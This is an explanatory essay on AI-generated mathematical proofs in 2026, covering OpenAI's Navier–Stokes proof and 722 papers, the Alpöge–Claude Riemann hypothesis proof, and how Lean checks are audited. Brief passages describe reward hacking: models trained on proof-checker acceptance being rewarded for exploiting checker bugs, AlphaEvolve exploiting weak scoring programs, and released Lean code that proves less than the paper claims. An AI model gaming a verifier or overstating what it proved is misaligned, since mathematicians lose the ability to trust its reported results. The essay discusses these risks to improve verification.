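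The unit distance disproof in May 2026 was the first result produced autonomously by AI that Litt found exciting in itself. Earlier ones had interested him mainly as signs of what was coming. Alon wrote that the disproof had convinced him it was "hard to overestimate" how much AI could change mathematics. Gowers bet that progress would not level off soon, and that people would find many later solutions harder to explain away. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that by August GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He said it felt as if somebody had pulled the rug out from under his feet.

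Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in July, had already stopped taking graduate students because he could not promise them a research career. He then announced he would take leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Tao's forecast changed less than other people's, since he had predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable co-author by 2026. But in October 2025 he recommended AI mainly for tedious work such as literature searches, and by August 2026 he was asking what mathematicians should do if it could handle much of their research.

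These are the people who wrote about it or whom journalists chose to quote, so they may not be typical. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought in August that most mathematicians still did not realise what the models could do. Among those who did, the argument had partly moved on from whether the machines could do the work. Weinreich took it for granted that they could when he wrote the first draft of his call for total opposition in the last week of July.

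In July Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. Seven weeks later OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

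## Navier–Stokes and the 722 papers

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026. It was 166 pages long and came with 616,000 lines of Lean. Four weeks later the company posted 722 more papers on hundreds of open problems. Nobody could read that much mathematics quickly, so belief in it depended heavily on Lean. This worked well for the Navier–Stokes proof, but fewer than half of the 722 papers came with any Lean code, and some of that code did not state the theorem that the paper announced.

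### Blow-up with a smooth force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, for example from a propeller. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call a blow-up or singularity. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mark a point where the equations stop describing fluids.

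The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem offers four statements to prove. A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D say that some smooth force can make a fluid break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in which the fluid starts at rest.

A and C could both be true, because A covers only fluids with no outside force acting on them, while C allows one. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem because they assumed it makes no difference, and some may feel that the proof uses a loophole. The proof solves the prize problem as written, but it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

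It may seem like cheating to add a force, and it would be if the force itself became infinite. A much simpler equation shows the difficulty:

du/dt = u² + f

Suppose u is 2/(1 − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1. Then du/dt is 2/(1 − t)² and u² is 4/(1 − t)², so f has to be −2/(1 − t)². Because f also becomes infinite, the example shows nothing. If u is 1/(1 − t) instead, du/dt and u² both grow without limit, but they are equal, so they cancel and f is zero.

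OpenAI's proof does something similar for a fluid in three dimensions. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth.

### How the agents worked

By its own account, OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. It gave statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others.

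Nearly 100 agents also worked on an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In about 50 hours they proved that solutions to these equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

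The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours on the Lean version. Agents exchanged 2.7 million messages during the work on Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

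The agents found the proof, but OpenAI's staff chose which problems to drop and when to share ideas between groups.

### The dispute over credit

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, came up with the idea of using a force and much of the method. They built a singular flow by adding up infinitely many well-behaved layers, and by 2023 they had used this approach to make a version of the Euler equations blow up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of those forces was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story.

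Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year extending this work with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. In August they found a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force and checked it in Lean. They posted the result shortly before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, along with a statement by Buckmaster about his dealings with the company.

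Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had started working on the forced version after hearing about the pair's progress, and whether their private Codex sessions had played any part. He also alleged that Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he worked for a competitor, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The participants' accounts of their private conversations differ, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

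OpenAI acknowledged that the rumour had prompted its effort, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had priority for the forced Euler result. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. But OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

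OpenAI's Navier–Stokes method resembles the pair's, but this is weak evidence of a leak because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the strategy and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's Euler result also differs from the pair's in needing no force. Outsiders cannot settle the question about training data, because only OpenAI can examine the data. Whatever else reached the company, the rumour itself was valuable because it suggested that such a problem could now be solved.

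A smaller dispute had already arisen in August over OpenAI's work on soficity, a problem about approximating infinite groups by permutations of finite sets. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute ideas correctly in the paper, but he blamed the "big PR machine" for a press release that left out two recent papers by other people.

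### A proof that nobody had read

The European Mathematical Society published its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) two days after the proof. The society called the proof a milestone, although it wrote that the problem "may finally have been resolved." It named Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng as the source of a closely related strategy. It worried that most mathematicians had no access to the model, but it joined "in admiration and celebration of this achievement."

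Mathematicians soon stopped doubting the result. In October, seven specialists in formal proof wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that there seemed to be little doubt it was correct, even though the prose proof was "mostly incomprehensible". Soon after the announcement, Gamburd wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that, as far as anyone had publicly stated, no human had read all 166 pages. Hales had waited years for his referees and then spent another decade on Flyspeck, whereas OpenAI had a formal proof before it told anybody.

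Gamburd compares this with the earlier Euler proof, whose main ideas Buckmaster explained to Terence Tao in half an hour by phone. He argues that proofs are likely to become even less readable because companies train models to satisfy the proof checker, which does not test whether a person can follow the argument. This seems right if companies reward only acceptance by the checker. A company could also reward readability, but that is harder to score automatically.

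Researchers had also begun to use Lean to establish priority. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes Lean as a "time-stamp", a way to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a fourth result, about a modified version of Navier–Stokes, partly because Lean had not finished checking it.

### The October release

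On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, arranged in 372 groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. Tao had complained in August that companies did not report their failures, and this figure gives a rough idea of how often OpenAI's model failed.

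The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) singles out one result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. It quotes a mathematician as saying that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked." Avigad and colleagues also found "astonishing and important mathematics" in the collection, but they thought most of the papers were impenetrable and written with remarkable disregard for readers.

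OpenAI warned in a note accompanying the files that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). It withdrew three papers in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). A sign error led to the withdrawals, and none of the three papers had Lean code. By 8 October OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen others.

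Kevin Buzzard went through the Lean files and wrote about them on Xena in November. He found that about 45 per cent of the papers had some Lean code. But of 290 theorems that came with code, the code for about 38 did not even state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but is not the conjecture.

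Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. His impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), citing a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure as 300 "top-line results" checked by Lean, against 719 remaining manuscripts. The two counts are hard to reconcile, and OpenAI may have counted some partial results as complete. In any case, many of the papers had neither a formal proof nor a human reader when they appeared.

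### Does the Lean statement match the paper?

Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has checked a theorem. The first is whether the formal statement means the same as the statement in the paper.

His example, described earlier, is a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets a, b and c be zero. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and probably notice the mistake. Requiring the three numbers to be positive fixes it. Other mistakes are easier to miss. If the author had written "there exist" instead of "for all", the statement would say only that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for some numbers with n at least 3. This has a one-line proof, since 1³ + 1³ is not 1³, and Lean would accept it.

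A Lean expert can read a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thought the strongest evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's code proved the theorem.

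This is real evidence, because a wrong definition that left a group off the list would have made the theorem false. But it doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally included every group, the theorem would be trivially true.

### Compiling 13 million lines

Next, somebody has to compile the code by running it through Lean from beginning to end. This can be a serious obstacle. On 4 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof had 13 million lines. According to Hales, Mathlib, the shared Lean library that human experts review, has about 2.5 million.

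Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code before the announcement. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because code written by an AI could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine. Anyone can check a Lean proof in principle, but few mathematicians have a computer that powerful.

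The achievement "hardly caused a stir", Fortnow wrote. Nobody had doubted Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, so mathematicians learned very little from the check about whether it was true. Buzzard praised the work but said he would continue with his own formal version of a more modern proof. Avigad and colleagues, including Buzzard, expect Anthropic's code to have little lasting value, because people want formal proofs that they can reuse and improve. They cite a group working on sphere packing in eight dimensions. After the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof of the theorem before the group did, the group found it easier to throw away the company's code and write its own, with help from AI, than to clean up what the company had written.

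In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how untidy such code is by comparing 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. Forty per cent of OpenAI's proofs would have been shorter without the intermediate claims they stated, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's. Aryal also calculated how much each proof could save by proving repeated pieces once and reusing them. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible saving and Mathlib's achieved 73 per cent. Some of this difference comes from automatic routines, and the gap was smaller, 55 against 86 per cent, for proofs that used none. The untidy proofs are no less valid, but they are harder to learn from.

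### Axioms and a second kernel

The third question is which axioms a proof uses. Lean lets an author add an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof, so code can compile even if it relies on a false axiom. Someone could declare Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom, "prove" it in one line by citing the axiom, and then derive any statement from the contradiction with 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

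Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on with a single command. Most of modern mathematics needs only three: one about when two statements count as equal, one about grouping equivalent objects together, and the axiom of choice. An extra axiom may stand for an old theorem that nobody has formalised yet, so it isn't necessarily a sign of cheating. But readers need to know about it, because the new result then depends on a theorem that Lean has not checked.

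Buzzard's last question is whether a second kernel accepts the proof. Lean's kernel turned out to have a soundness bug in 2026, meaning it could accept a proof of something false. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a post-mortem in August. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so one accepted proof of a falsehood could be used to "prove" any theorem. If an independently written kernel also checks the proof, a false result gets through only if both kernels wrongly accept it.

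People had asked for stricter checks before the bug came to light. On a Lean discussion forum in May 2025, Rute (2025) proposed an official tool that would track axioms and recheck finished proofs in a trusted kernel, because the existing tools might rely on "buggy components". Comparator, which matches a submitted proof against a statement written beforehand, now does much of this, and its settings list the permitted axioms. According to Lean, users can also have Comparator run a separate kernel called nanoda, although the sample settings leave it off.

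The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that may be "malicious", a category that includes AI-written proofs nobody has reviewed. This caution is sensible because training that rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof also rewards it for exploiting a bug in the checker, much as AlphaEvolve exploited weak scoring programs.

The website Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files and described the results in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted all 26. But two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an axiom that the site had not mentioned. Thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This is one small collection, but it suggests that checking whether the words match the code deserves at least as much attention as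 checking whether a kernel accepts the proof.

For many of the 722 papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions when Buzzard wrote. He had no reason to think any of the tests would fail, and he pointed out that anyone was free to run them.

### The prose beside the proof

A paper may pass all four tests and still contain a faulty argument, because Lean does not check the prose. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the formal and informal versions in OpenAI's October release "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

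Suppose a paper claims in a lemma that some quantity is at most 2, but the Lean version proves only that it is at most 4. If the main theorem only requires the quantity to be at most 10, the theorem is true and Lean has checked it. But the lemma in the paper may be false, and another mathematician who relies on the figure 2 may publish a false result. Readers could avoid this by using the Lean version, but they would have to find it in the code and be able to read it.

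Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a broader objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this "basically an appeal to authority". He says a mathematician learns by trying to refute a claim and discovering why the attempt fails. For example, people who try to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon see why it can't. Mathematicians can leave the checking to Lean, but then they miss what they would have learned from trying to refute the claim themselves.

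Friedman goes too far in suggesting that he does not know a result is true until he has studied it himself. By that standard, mathematicians would know very little outside their own specialities, and even referees seldom check every line. A proof that passes Buzzard's tests is usually a better reason to believe a result than a referee's report. Friedman has a stronger case against calling a problem solved on the day a company posts the files, before anyone outside the company has had time to learn anything from them.

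### Who signs the paper

In June 2026, before either release, an international group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. According to the technology site Noqta, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than a thousand researchers signed within a day, including Tao, Scholze and Buzzard. The declaration objects to companies that train models on people's work without consent, bypass verification or fail to credit their sources, but it does not oppose the use of AI. It also warns that results become harder to evaluate when companies announce them in press releases and blog posts.

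OpenAI put only its own name on the Navier–Stokes paper and the 722 that followed. An anonymous Belgian researcher objected in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that readers cannot tell from the byline where the strategy came from, what the company's mathematicians contributed or what the agents did. Friedman suspects that OpenAI left its mathematicians' names off to show what its product could do.

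Other researchers have handled authorship differently. Seventy years earlier, Newell, Shaw and Simon listed the Logic Theorist as an author alongside themselves. Buckmaster and Alpöge signed their papers themselves, named the models they used and credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the underlying ideas.

Gamburd points out that publishing a theorem used to announce the result, identify who had contributed and show that somebody understood it, all at once. OpenAI said in August that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results, so readers know which company to tell about a mistake, but they have no named author to ask if they get stuck on page 90. Human names don't guarantee a readable paper either. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers he and Alpöge had rushed out, saying it "can only be described as AI slop."

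## The Riemann hypothesis proof

Ten weeks after he and Buckmaster rushed out their papers on fluids, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Instead of a paper, he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, before anybody could explain why it works.

### Primes and zeros

The link between the zeta function and the prime numbers comes from a formula of Leonhard Euler's. For any s greater than 1,

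1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The sum on the left uses every whole number, and the product on the right uses only the primes. Each factor on the right is the sum of a series. The first equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + ⋯. Multiplying these series together produces the term 1/nˢ exactly once for each whole number n, because a number factors into primes in only one way.

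In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the sum to complex values of s and showed that the places where the resulting function is zero control how the primes are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If so, the error in the usual estimate of the number of primes up to x grows little faster than √x. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million and the estimate is about 78,628, so the error is about 130, compared with 1,000 for √x.

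Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar sums with other coefficients. Mathematicians use one of them, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, to compare primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with primes that leave a remainder of 3.

People had good reason to be suspicious of the announcement. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

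### The note and the code

The archive had 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, about seven times as many lines as Mathlib. Alpöge had found the argument with Claude in about six weeks. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained in the note that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics, and that it would be inappropriate to post an enormous document nobody could read. So he released only the Lean code.

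A footnote mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later, Alpöge admitted that this was a joke and apologised for the confusion, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026). He also conceded that his code was full of rubbish but pointed out that it compiled.

The note does give some idea of the strategy. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof of a related version of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how many points a curve can have in a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has M zeros at each of N points, then N × M is at most D, so N is at most D/M, and for a given D this limit is lower when the zeros repeat more often.

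Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace repeated zeros in Riemann's own problem. Claude suggested a long chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would replace one repetition. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, the chain would have about √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He had chosen the general direction, but by his own account Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

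### Checking the statement

Kevin Buzzard published his four questions about Lean proofs eight days before the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through them in a joint statement on 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

Buzzard's first question was whether the formal statement means what people think it means. This was easier to answer than for most of OpenAI's October papers because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Alpöge had not written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) recounts how one early version nearly went wrong.

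The zeta function has no value at s = 1, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. But it is convenient in Lean for a function to have some value everywhere, and division by zero gives 0 by convention. Mathlib defines zeta in steps, using a function Λ₀ that causes no trouble anywhere:

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

ζ(s) = π^(s/2) × Λ(s) / Γ(s/2)

where Γ is a standard extension of the factorial. At s = 1 the last term of the first line is 1/0, which Lean takes to be 0. The factor that multiplies Λ(s) in the second line is 1, and Λ₀(1) is about 0.02. Lean's value for ζ(1) is therefore about 0.02 − 1 = −0.98.

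When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, it said that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even number, then s has real part ½. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the truth of this statement depended on Lean's value for ζ(1), which nobody had chosen. Had that value been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and an AI system could have "disproved" the hypothesis in a few lines. Loeffler and Michael Stoll used a fairly delicate calculation to prove that the value is not 0, and the current statement excludes s = 1 anyway. In 2025 they warned that AI systems might exploit such oversights.

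This history is a good reason to trust the statement, since people looked for mistakes in it when no proof was in sight. Other famous problems are less ready for formal verification. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay Institute prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. Someone would have to read those before certifying a proof.

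Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave sceptics another way to check the meaning. He connected Alpöge's theorem to statements that other people had shown to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and that do not mention zeta. In one of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, H is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. The statement is that for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most

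H + eᴴ log H.

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H is about 3.103, so the upper bound is about 28.3. Anyone who worries about how Lean defines zeta can look at this inequality instead.

### Rebuilding the proof

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a full check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Others wrote a short file containing Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and nothing from Alpöge. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly that statement.

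Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, had compiled the code himself by the first evening. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reported, about six hours before the joint statement, that he put the chance of an error at roughly zero. One official check against tampering had not yet been run.

The choice of kernels mattered more than it would have a year earlier. In July, Ramana Kumar had exploited a bug in Lean's kernel to produce a "proof" that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, reports that the independent checker nanoda also accepted the proof. It adds that Paulson knew of no case in which an independent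 checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

Lean's developers responded with stronger checkers, which de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* five weeks before Alpöge's release. One, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction if ordinary set theory has none. Compiler bugs could still affect it, so a second version, con-ron, is written in a different programming language. Both accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's official kernel and several checkers by other people, including nanoda. The checkers ran on the exported file, so even malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

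Claude had written con-leche and its consistency proof, under close supervision, so the same family of models produced both the theorem and one of its checkers. This overlap is less of a problem because Lean's official kernel had checked the consistency proof, and the kernels that other people had written did not depend on it. The guarantee is still slightly circular, because an undetected bug in the official kernel could in principle have affected con-leche's own proof. But the Riemann proof could be wrong only if every one of these programs missed its errors, which is far less likely than a few human readers missing one.

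Sutherland had once told *Scientific American* that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. After compiling the proof, he called it "a human triumph, and a day for celebration", according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The certification was less decisive outside mathematics, where many people shared a supposed debunking, as Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026).

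### An outsider's proof

Fukui asks whether an unknown author would have received the same help. Earlier in 2026, he had sent a number theory journal a sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for a mistake, because almost every claimed proof of this problem has one and few specialists would agree to search for it. Instead, the reviewer advised him to formalise the argument in Lean with the help of AI.

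Fukui took the advice, although he had never written any Lean. He formalized most of the argument, but one step failed. He had shown that certain polynomials are not perfect squares and had assumed that their values are therefore never square numbers. That does not follow, because the polynomial t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square number. He saw that he had not proved what the step needed when he had to state it separately.

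The reviewer had judged the paper by its type, and was right. The advice also gave Fukui a way to prove the reviewer wrong if his argument was sound, which most rejected authors do not get. Fukui accepts that Lean would have checked Alpöge's files the same way if a stranger had posted them. He doubts only that dozens of people would have lent a stranger their computers overnight. That does seem unlikely, since 17 million lines take a lot of computing to check, and Alpöge was a respected number theorist at a company with a recent record of correct results. People ordinarily use reputation to decide what to check first, and here it had no effect on what the kernels accepted.

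### Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proposed proof between meetings. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI". Its author, Alessandro Masullo, had worked on it for twelve years, and the manuscript ran to 940 pages. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the proof and to consult more experts before any announcement.

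Masullo started from a formula of André Weil's that equates a count of primes with a count of zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes had rewritten the formula to work for finitely many primes at a time, and Masullo tried to extend this to all of them. He then measured functions so coarsely that only zeros within a narrow strip around the critical line would count. If he could make the strip as narrow as he liked and the equation still held, no zero could lie off the line.

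Within eight hours, somebody had used AI to find errors, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). Masullo and Conrad already knew of some gaps. Vakil said that nobody could accept the proof until the problems were resolved (IANS, 2026). About ninety people then worked with coding agents to translate the manuscript into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, McBurnett recounts in *After the heroes* (2026). More seriously, they showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A proof that assumed Lagarias's inequality for every n would be circular in the same way, because that assumption is also equivalent to the hypothesis.

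The episode is more useful as evidence about refereeing than as a comparison of people and machines. A leading specialist had read the manuscript closely for months and was still optimistic, while ninety people with AI tools found the central fault in at most ten days. Comparing people and machines here would be unfair because Masullo had not meant to publish for another year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that by Masullo's own account the draft was far from ready. Some of the 293 false statements may also be easy to repair.

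Vakil said openly how much he was relying on Conrad's judgement, and he asked readers to check the draft and formalise it rather than believe it. Mathematicians tested the human proof at least as strictly as the machine's, and the human proof failed.

### The shorter version

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, a fifty-eighth of the original, and comes with a guide. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code. Rubinstein's group ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all six had accepted it by the next day. A substantially simpler proof of the four-colour theorem came 21 years after Appel and Haken's.

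Mathematicians also began to build on the result, which is one mark of acceptance. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to the zeta functions of many other number systems, though the extension depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean.

Readable accounts were slower to appear. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, both written with the help of AI models. The longer one derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it fully proves. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account with Claude and listed the steps it accepts without proof. Bartosz Naskręcki built an online map of the argument with links to the code. These are useful for studying the proof, but at the end of November no one had written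 out a complete version for human readers, and Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### The Clay Institute's rules

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. The institute's 2018 rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance before it awards a prize. A note on a personal website and an archive of code do not appear to meet the publication requirement. Even if a journal had published a full paper on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before November 2028.

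Fukui thinks the rules belong to a period when nobody could check correctness directly, so the institute had to wait and see whether mistakes turned up. For any problem that already has an agreed formal statement, he would use a kernel to decide whether a proof is correct. With a public list of such statements, everyone would know in advance exactly what they had to prove. One such list, Formal Conjectures, already exists and includes the magic-square problem.

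He is right that waiting two years would add little to anyone's confidence in this proof. But the committee also has to decide who deserves the prize, and a kernel check doesn't show how much credit should go to Alpöge, Claude, Anthropic or the mathematicians whose theorems the proof uses. A complete, readable account would make that much easier to judge, because people could see which ideas were new. Requiring publication at least gives somebody a reason to write one. The two-year wait is harder to defend for a proof like this one.

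### Is it a proof?

Two philosophers objected to the word itself. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, do not base their case on a suspected error in the code. They argue roughly as follows:

1. For most of history, someone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and other people could learn those ideas from the proof.
2. A proof therefore gives a reader reasons of their own for believing the theorem. In principle they can check it without trusting anybody.
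3. Ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, so people have come to regard the complete formal proof as the ideal.
4. Now that AI can produce formal proofs in bulk, mathematicians can see that these lack much of what they wanted from a proof.
5. They should therefore adopt a different ideal, in which a proof must be intelligible, possible to share, and a source of insight.

The second step separates Alpöge's proof from ordinary ones less clearly than it may seem to. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran the checks themselves, so they did not have to take Alpöge's word for anything, though they did have to trust their software and hardware. Most other mathematicians relied on testimony, in the form of the joint statement, as most mathematicians do for theorems outside their field. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred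 authors, and Fukui points out that no referee ever read all of it.

De Toffoli and Duede could answer that somebody has understood each part of the classification, even if nobody has understood all of it. Alpöge's proof does differ in this respect, since as far as anyone has said, it has parts that no person, including Alpöge, has understood.

If a proof must by definition be intelligible, however, whether something counts as a proof can change over time. The Lean files would not have been a proof on 21 November, but they could become one later, with no change to the code, once enough people had learned to follow them. Teller made much the same point against Tymoczko when they argued about the four-colour theorem. One could reply that the readable account will be the proof and that the Lean files are only strong evidence that one exists. That is consistent, but it makes much of the dispute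 a matter of vocabulary.

Their claim about value has more substance, and Fukui agrees with much of it. He writes that mathematicians still have an "understanding debt" after establishing that the theorem is true, because an idea that nobody understands is hard to apply to another problem. This is close to Thurston's view of what mathematics is for. It also explains why the joint statement ended by looking forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

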